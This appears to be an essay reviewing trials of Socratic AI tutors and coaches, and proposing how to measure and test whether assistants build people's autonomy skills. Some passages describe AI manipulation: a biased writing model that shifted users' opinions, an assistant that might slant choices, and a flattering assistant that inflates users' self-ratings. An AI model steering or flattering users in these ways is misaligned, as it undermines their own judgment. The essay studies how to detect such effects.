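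They also built a chatbot for people choosing a direction in academic research, and studied 223 conversations with it. Users responded positively to about 65 per cent of its messages. Those who kept expecting direct answers were about half as engaged as those who went along with the questions. This may mean questioning engages people, or that people who like questions stay to answer them.

### Students who say it made them think

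Whether people feel they reflected more is the easiest outcome to measure, but it establishes little alone, as a pilot at the University of Trento shows. Valentini and Montresor, in *Dialogic AI Scaffolding*, had programming students attempt a task and then ask ChatGPT to question them or play devil's advocate. About 86 students took part, but only 17 answered the end-of-course questionnaire. Nine of them agreed that they had reflected more deeply because the AI asked questions instead of giving answers. The pilot had no comparison group, and students who found the exercise tedious were probably less likely to answer the questionnaire.

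In a more ambitious German study, *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), Degen planned to compare a Socratic tutor with an ordinary chatbot among about 80 students training to teach biology. The students would write a research question, refine it with one of the chatbots, and then write another on a different topic. Degen predicted that students with the Socratic tutor would report more reflection and do better on the new topic. He also predicted that experts would rate their refined questions lower than the other group's, since an ordinary chatbot can simply supply a good question.

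*Beyond Automation* (Degen and Asanov, 2025) is an early report on a study of 65 students at the University of Kassel in the summer of 2025. The 36 students who had a Socratic AI tutor reported significantly more support for critical, independent and reflective thinking. Degen and Asanov presented this as a challenge to claims that generative AI makes people less skilled.

The fuller results give less support to that challenge. *AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026) reports that the type of tutor affected how students worked more than what they produced. Students again reported more reflection with the Socratic tutor, while those with the ordinary chatbot valued its speed and usefulness. Independent raters found that research questions improved somewhat in both groups, with no detectable difference between them.

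The published summary is unclear about transfer to new topics. Right after reporting no difference in quality, it says that transfer "likewise showed statistically clear overall advantage". The word "likewise" suggests that a "no" is missing before "statistically", so the study isn't reliable evidence of transfer.

The study also does not show that Socratic tutoring has no effect, because it could easily have missed a modest benefit. If each student counts once, a comparison of 36 people with 29 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary). That would be a very large effect for a few sessions with a chatbot. Several students took part more than once, which makes the study slightly more sensitive.

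*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) compared Maike, the chatbot that questions students about their essays, with a general educational chatbot in a classroom trial of 65 secondary-school students. Both chatbots used the same language model and the same interface, with one mode for thinking and another for writing, so the trial isolates the effect of how Maike chooses and asks questions better than most comparisons do.

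About 40 per cent of the students improved their essay scores. Favero and colleagues emphasize that Maike's users had more dialogue about ideas (56 per cent against 44) and moved back and forth between discussing and editing. Students who carried ideas from the discussion into their essays also tended to gain more marks, although a keen student might do both with any chatbot. This is evidence of assisted reflection, because every student had a chatbot available while revising. The scores don't show how well any of them would argue without one.

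### After the tutor is gone

In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) report a longer trial at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course to one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. The Socratic tutor asked open-ended questions instead of giving solutions. The other tutor answered a poor request only after the student improved it or accepted a suggested improvement. Students took a test before and after each session, and 66 of them attended the third.

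Students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the programming tasks in the first session. By the third they did about as well as the others, and their test scores rose 0.72 of a standard deviation more than the others' did. That figure probably overstates the tutor's effect, because the Socratic group had started the session about half a standard deviation behind, and people who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, however anyone teaches them. By Brender and colleagues' estimates, the group finished only about 0.2 of a standard deviation ahead.

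The students then spent three weeks on a project, for which 52 of them used a chatbot without either kind of tutoring. Of the 29 who had earlier used the Socratic tutor, 13 used the chatbot mainly to understand the material, compared with 4 of the other 23. Those 23 were more likely to make vague requests for help with errors.

This suggests that the Socratic sessions had some lasting effect. The students had a new task and nobody was questioning them, yet more of them asked for explanations. But they still had a chatbot, so the project doesn't show how they would have managed alone. The trial also had no group without an AI tutor, so it doesn't show whether either tutor was better than an ordinary lab session. And the students were volunteers on a graduate course, who presumably already had plenty of practice at learning.

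Scores rose more with the Socratic tutor than with the other tutor, but students rated the Socratic one less helpful for learning. In Kassel, students gave the Socratic tutor better reports, but there was no detectable difference in their work. A developer who relied on students' ratings could therefore reject a tutor that teaches well or keep one that merely feels thoughtful.

Brender and colleagues also summarize research by Hamsa Bastani and others that gives a reason to worry about ordinary chatbots. Students with unrestricted access to generative AI performed better while they had it, but once they lost access, they could perform worse than students who had never had it. Safeguards that made the AI teach more and answer less reduced the harm.

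There is some evidence of transfer in schoolwork. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory randomized trial in British classrooms, reports an advantage for AI-supported tutoring only when students met a new problem. But human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, as it drafted the messages. One tutor said that students "quite often" got frustrated by its questions and lost interest, so the tutor overrode it. An assistant that someone uses alone at home has no such supervisor.

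*AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots*, a study of 90 men and boys learning English in Iran, did include a group without AI. According to Favero and colleagues' summary, learners who used a Socratic agent gained more in critical thinking and argumentation than those who used an ordinary chatbot or no AI. These abilities are closer than robotics to the reasoning skills Meyers describes, but they are only part of autonomy competency.

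### How an assistant might weaken judgment

An assistant could affect people's judgment without ever making a decision for them. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue. The model shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. This somewhat supports the worry that a warm sentence about family in Clare's letter could strengthen her preference. But a settled view about one's own marriage may be harder to shift than the opinions in the experiment.

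People may also fail to notice how much the assistant is doing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes research in which language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about how well they had done. Most had asked a single question and never followed up. In another study, access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did better than the doctors.

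This overconfidence could be worse than a wrong answer when the decision is personal. If Owen asks an assistant to list the pros and cons of medicine, he may get a better list than he could write and conclude that he has thought the matter through. He won't get an exam result that shows he hasn't.

The damage isn't inevitable. De Jong also cites research on chess players who used AI feedback, which found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. A player who tries to work out why a move was bad gets practice that a player who only checks the score misses. This fits the Lausanne result about students who asked for explanations. It also raises the question of which people choose to use AI this way.

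### Who benefits from being asked to reflect

De Jong's paper discusses open problems rather than reporting an experiment, but it brings together evidence that people respond differently to prompts to reflect. Much of that evidence concerns "cognitive forcing", which means making people think for themselves before or while they see an AI's suggestion, for instance by withholding the suggestion until they have committed to an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this made people less likely to accept bad suggestions. The benefit was greatest among people with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

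De Jong and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment. They also found that participants engaged with the exercise when they felt able to reason about the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI.

Both findings are discouraging for the people Meyers worries about. Irene has had little chance to discover whether she enjoys thinking about what she wants. A woman who has learned to distrust her own judgment may feel incapable of answering the assistant's questions, and ask it what she should do. If personal decisions work like the tasks in these experiments, questions will most help people who already think well and confidently. But need for cognition isn't the same as autonomy competency. A person may love crossword puzzles and never examine her marriage, and the experiments didn't cover personal questions of that kind.

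De Jong adds that people may get used to a prompt. Computer users learn to dismiss security warnings without reading them, and a user who sees "What matters most to you here?" before every large decision might learn to type "family" without thinking. Even if she keeps answering sincerely, she may not develop a habit of reflecting without the prompt.

A system could try to ask more questions of users who need them and fewer of the rest. De Jong points out that the system would then have to judge each user's competence, which takes some control away from the user. An assistant that gradually hands over the questioning, as Owen's might, would partly avoid this problem because he could take over as quickly as he liked. None of the trials described here tested this.

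Most of the evidence about decisions with AI also comes from single sessions. De Jong notes that even longer studies usually measure whether people trust the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

### Preparing to face the boss

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the volition skills. It presents Trucey, an AI coach for employees who have to ask their managers for something difficult. In one scenario, an hourly worker has been on bad terms with the boss for two months and has to ask again for time off. Trucey offers advice a little at a time, then plays the boss so the user can practise.

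Of the experiment's 267 participants, 134 used Trucey, 66 used ChatGPT, and 67 read a handbook based on negotiation theory. They answered questions about their fear, confidence and preparedness before and after the task. Trucey reduced fear the most, although its advantage over ChatGPT was small (0.23 standard deviations). The handbook scored higher than both AI systems on ease of use and psychological empowerment, a survey measure of how capable and in control people feel.

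Interviews with 15 participants helped explain this. They valued rehearsing an uncomfortable conversation with the AI, but it gave its advice in fragments, and some felt overwhelmed or unsure whether they had covered everything. The handbook let them see all the advice at once and prepare at their own speed. An AI adviser that answers every message can evidently leave people feeling less in control than a document does.

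All of these are feelings about a negotiation that didn't take place, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold their ground with a real boss. Less fear also isn't always an improvement. Ruth, who didn't apply to manage the post office, was afraid because the last applicant spent a year on the early shift. If a coach had calmed her without reducing that risk, she might have judged her situation less accurately.

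The study at least concerned people with less power than the person they had to face. No published trial appears to have tested an assistant with people whom oppression had kept from developing autonomy skills. The experiments described here recruited students and online volunteers, and didn't measure whether their upbringing had discouraged them from finding out what they wanted. Sixty-two per cent of the students in Kassel were women, but that doesn't show how their parents had raised them. Any claim that an assistant would help Irene therefore extrapolates from people who may be very unlike her.

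### What the Index of Autonomous Functioning captures

A trial with people like Irene would need a way to measure autonomy competency. The obvious candidate is the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire from self-determination theory, the psychological theory behind many "autonomy-supporting" chatbots. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012), in *The index of autonomous functioning*, began with 198 statements, tested them on 1,432 people, and kept 15. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (completely true).

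Five statements concern authorship, such as "My whole self stands behind the important decisions I make". Five concern interest-taking, or curiosity about one's own feelings and reasons, such as "I often reflect on why I react the way I do". The remaining five concern susceptibility to control, such as "I do a lot of things to avoid feeling ashamed". Researchers average each set of answers, add the averages for authorship and interest-taking, and subtract the average for susceptibility to control. The total can range from −3 to 9.

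The index is usefully short, and answers to the statements within each set agree well with one another. Interest-taking overlaps with Meyers's introspection, and low susceptibility to control is related to volition. Martin, the surgeon whose parents made him feel guilty, would probably score badly on the statement about shame if he answered honestly. In a study of 91 American undergraduates, those who remembered their parents as supporting their autonomy scored somewhat higher on the index (a correlation of 0.29). Meyers would expect this, although the students were describing both themselves and their parents.

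But the index records how people see themselves and doesn't test what they can do. Someone can be fascinated by her feelings and still consistently misread them. The index also contains nothing about imagining alternatives or reasoning well.

Hill's Deferential Wife is philosophers' standard example of a woman who doesn't govern herself, yet she could get an ordinary total score. She stands wholeheartedly behind her decisions, so suppose she averages 5 on authorship. She doesn't feel pressured or ashamed, so suppose she averages 1 on susceptibility to control. Suppose she also has no curiosity about her motives and averages 1 on interest-taking. Adding authorship and interest-taking and subtracting susceptibility to control gives her a total of 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. The average totals in the seven studies that Weinstein and colleagues report ranged from 4.95 to 5.16.

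Suppose she then spends a few months with a good questioner. She becomes curious about her reasons (4), is less sure that her decisions are her own (3), and notices how often she acts to avoid feeling guilty (3). Her total falls to 3 + 4 − 3 = 4. A trial that relied on the index would count the drop as harm, though it may be the first sign that her skills are growing.

People who want to make a good impression also tend to score higher on the index, which had a correlation of 0.33 with a measure of this tendency. Weinstein and colleagues showed that the index still predicted several other things, such as accepting one's own faults, after they controlled for it. This would be harder to correct for in a trial of AI assistants, because a flattering assistant could raise its users' scores simply by telling them how well they know their own minds.

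### Testing the skills directly

Researchers could instead test these skills by giving people tasks. To test introspection, they might ask a woman to predict how she will feel during several activities next week, then message her during each one to ask how she feels. Her predictions should become more accurate if she gets better at noticing and interpreting her feelings. To test imagination, they could ask her to describe a decision she faces and list her options. Judges would score whether she could really pursue the options and how much they differ, since ten versions of the same plan don't show much imagination.

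To test reasoning, researchers could give her a story in which someone else's decision depends on an unexamined assumption, and see whether she finds the assumption. To test volition, they could ask her to write down something she has resolved to do, then ask a month later whether she did it. They would also have to ask what she stood to lose by doing it, or they would mistake Ruth's prudence for weakness.

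Meyers holds that the skills must work together, so testing each one separately isn't enough. An interviewer could also ask each person how she reached a recent decision. Judges would then rate whether she consulted her feelings, considered alternatives and responded to new information. As far as possible, they should rate her without knowing what she chose.

Researchers can test such an interview on the imaginary cases before using it in a trial. It should rate Martin differently from the more skilled version of him who thinks hard about medicine and becomes the same surgeon, and the Deferential Wife differently from the woman who has thought for months about moving for her husband's job. Judges who rate people mainly by whether they did something unconventional are measuring the wrong thing.

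Even with good tests, researchers couldn't certify what a person really wants. Meyers thinks that only the individual can ultimately judge how autonomous she is. Researchers could ask someone a year after a choice whether she would make it again, but if she says yes, it may be because she chose well or because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. The tests would measure her ability to find out what she wants, which an assistant might improve.

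### A decisive trial

The trial would need adults who expect to make several real decisions within about a year. The researchers could recruit through adult education colleges and job centres as well as universities, and test everyone's skills at the start. They should also ask what options each person has and what penalties she faces, because people like Ruth and Dora might not act differently however much their skills improved.

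They would assign people at random to one of four groups. The first would get an assistant that answers requests, offers to ask questions about large decisions, and gradually leaves the questioning to the user. The second would get an ordinary assistant based on the same model. The third would get a printed workbook with similar questions and information, since a handbook did so well compared with Trucey. The fourth would get nothing until the trial ended.

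After three months the researchers would take away the assistants and the workbooks. A month later they would test everyone's unaided skills. A year later they would interview people about a decision that had come up since then and that they hadn't discussed with any assistant. The interview would measure whether people used the skills in their own lives. If Owen had used the assistant to think about medicine, for example, the interviewer might ask how he decided whether to move in with his girlfriend.

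Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.3 of a standard deviation. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3², or about 174 people in each group. If four in ten drop out, the trial has to start with 290 people in each of four groups, or 1,160 altogether. Testing whether the less skilled half benefit more than the other half, by the same margin, requires about four times as many people. That comparison matters most for Meyers's question, and a study of 65 students has almost no chance of settling it.

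The researchers should try to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who gave up. If only the people who enjoyed the questions are left at the end, the assistant will look better than it is.

The researchers would also have to check whether the assistant steers people. Suppose more people in the questioning group took up training or left their partners. Better reflective skills might explain this, or the questions might have been slanted. To find out, they could randomly vary which option the assistant examines first. If the order affects people's choices, the assistant is influencing them in a way unrelated to what they want.

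The study should have a stopping rule in case of harm. The researchers would need to watch for people who become distressed, or who trust their own judgment less each month. If someone could no longer decide anything without opening the assistant, that would be a reason to stop. A dip in confidence in the second week wouldn't be, because people examining their lives for the first time can be expected to feel some doubt.

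If the questioning assistant did better than the ordinary one but no better than the workbook, the gain would come from the questions, which a college could print cheaply. If its users reflected well during the three months they had it but no better than anyone else afterwards, it would have helped them reflect without teaching them to do so on their own. The best evidence for cultivating these skills would be a lasting gain among people who began with weak skills, with no shared tendency in what they chose.
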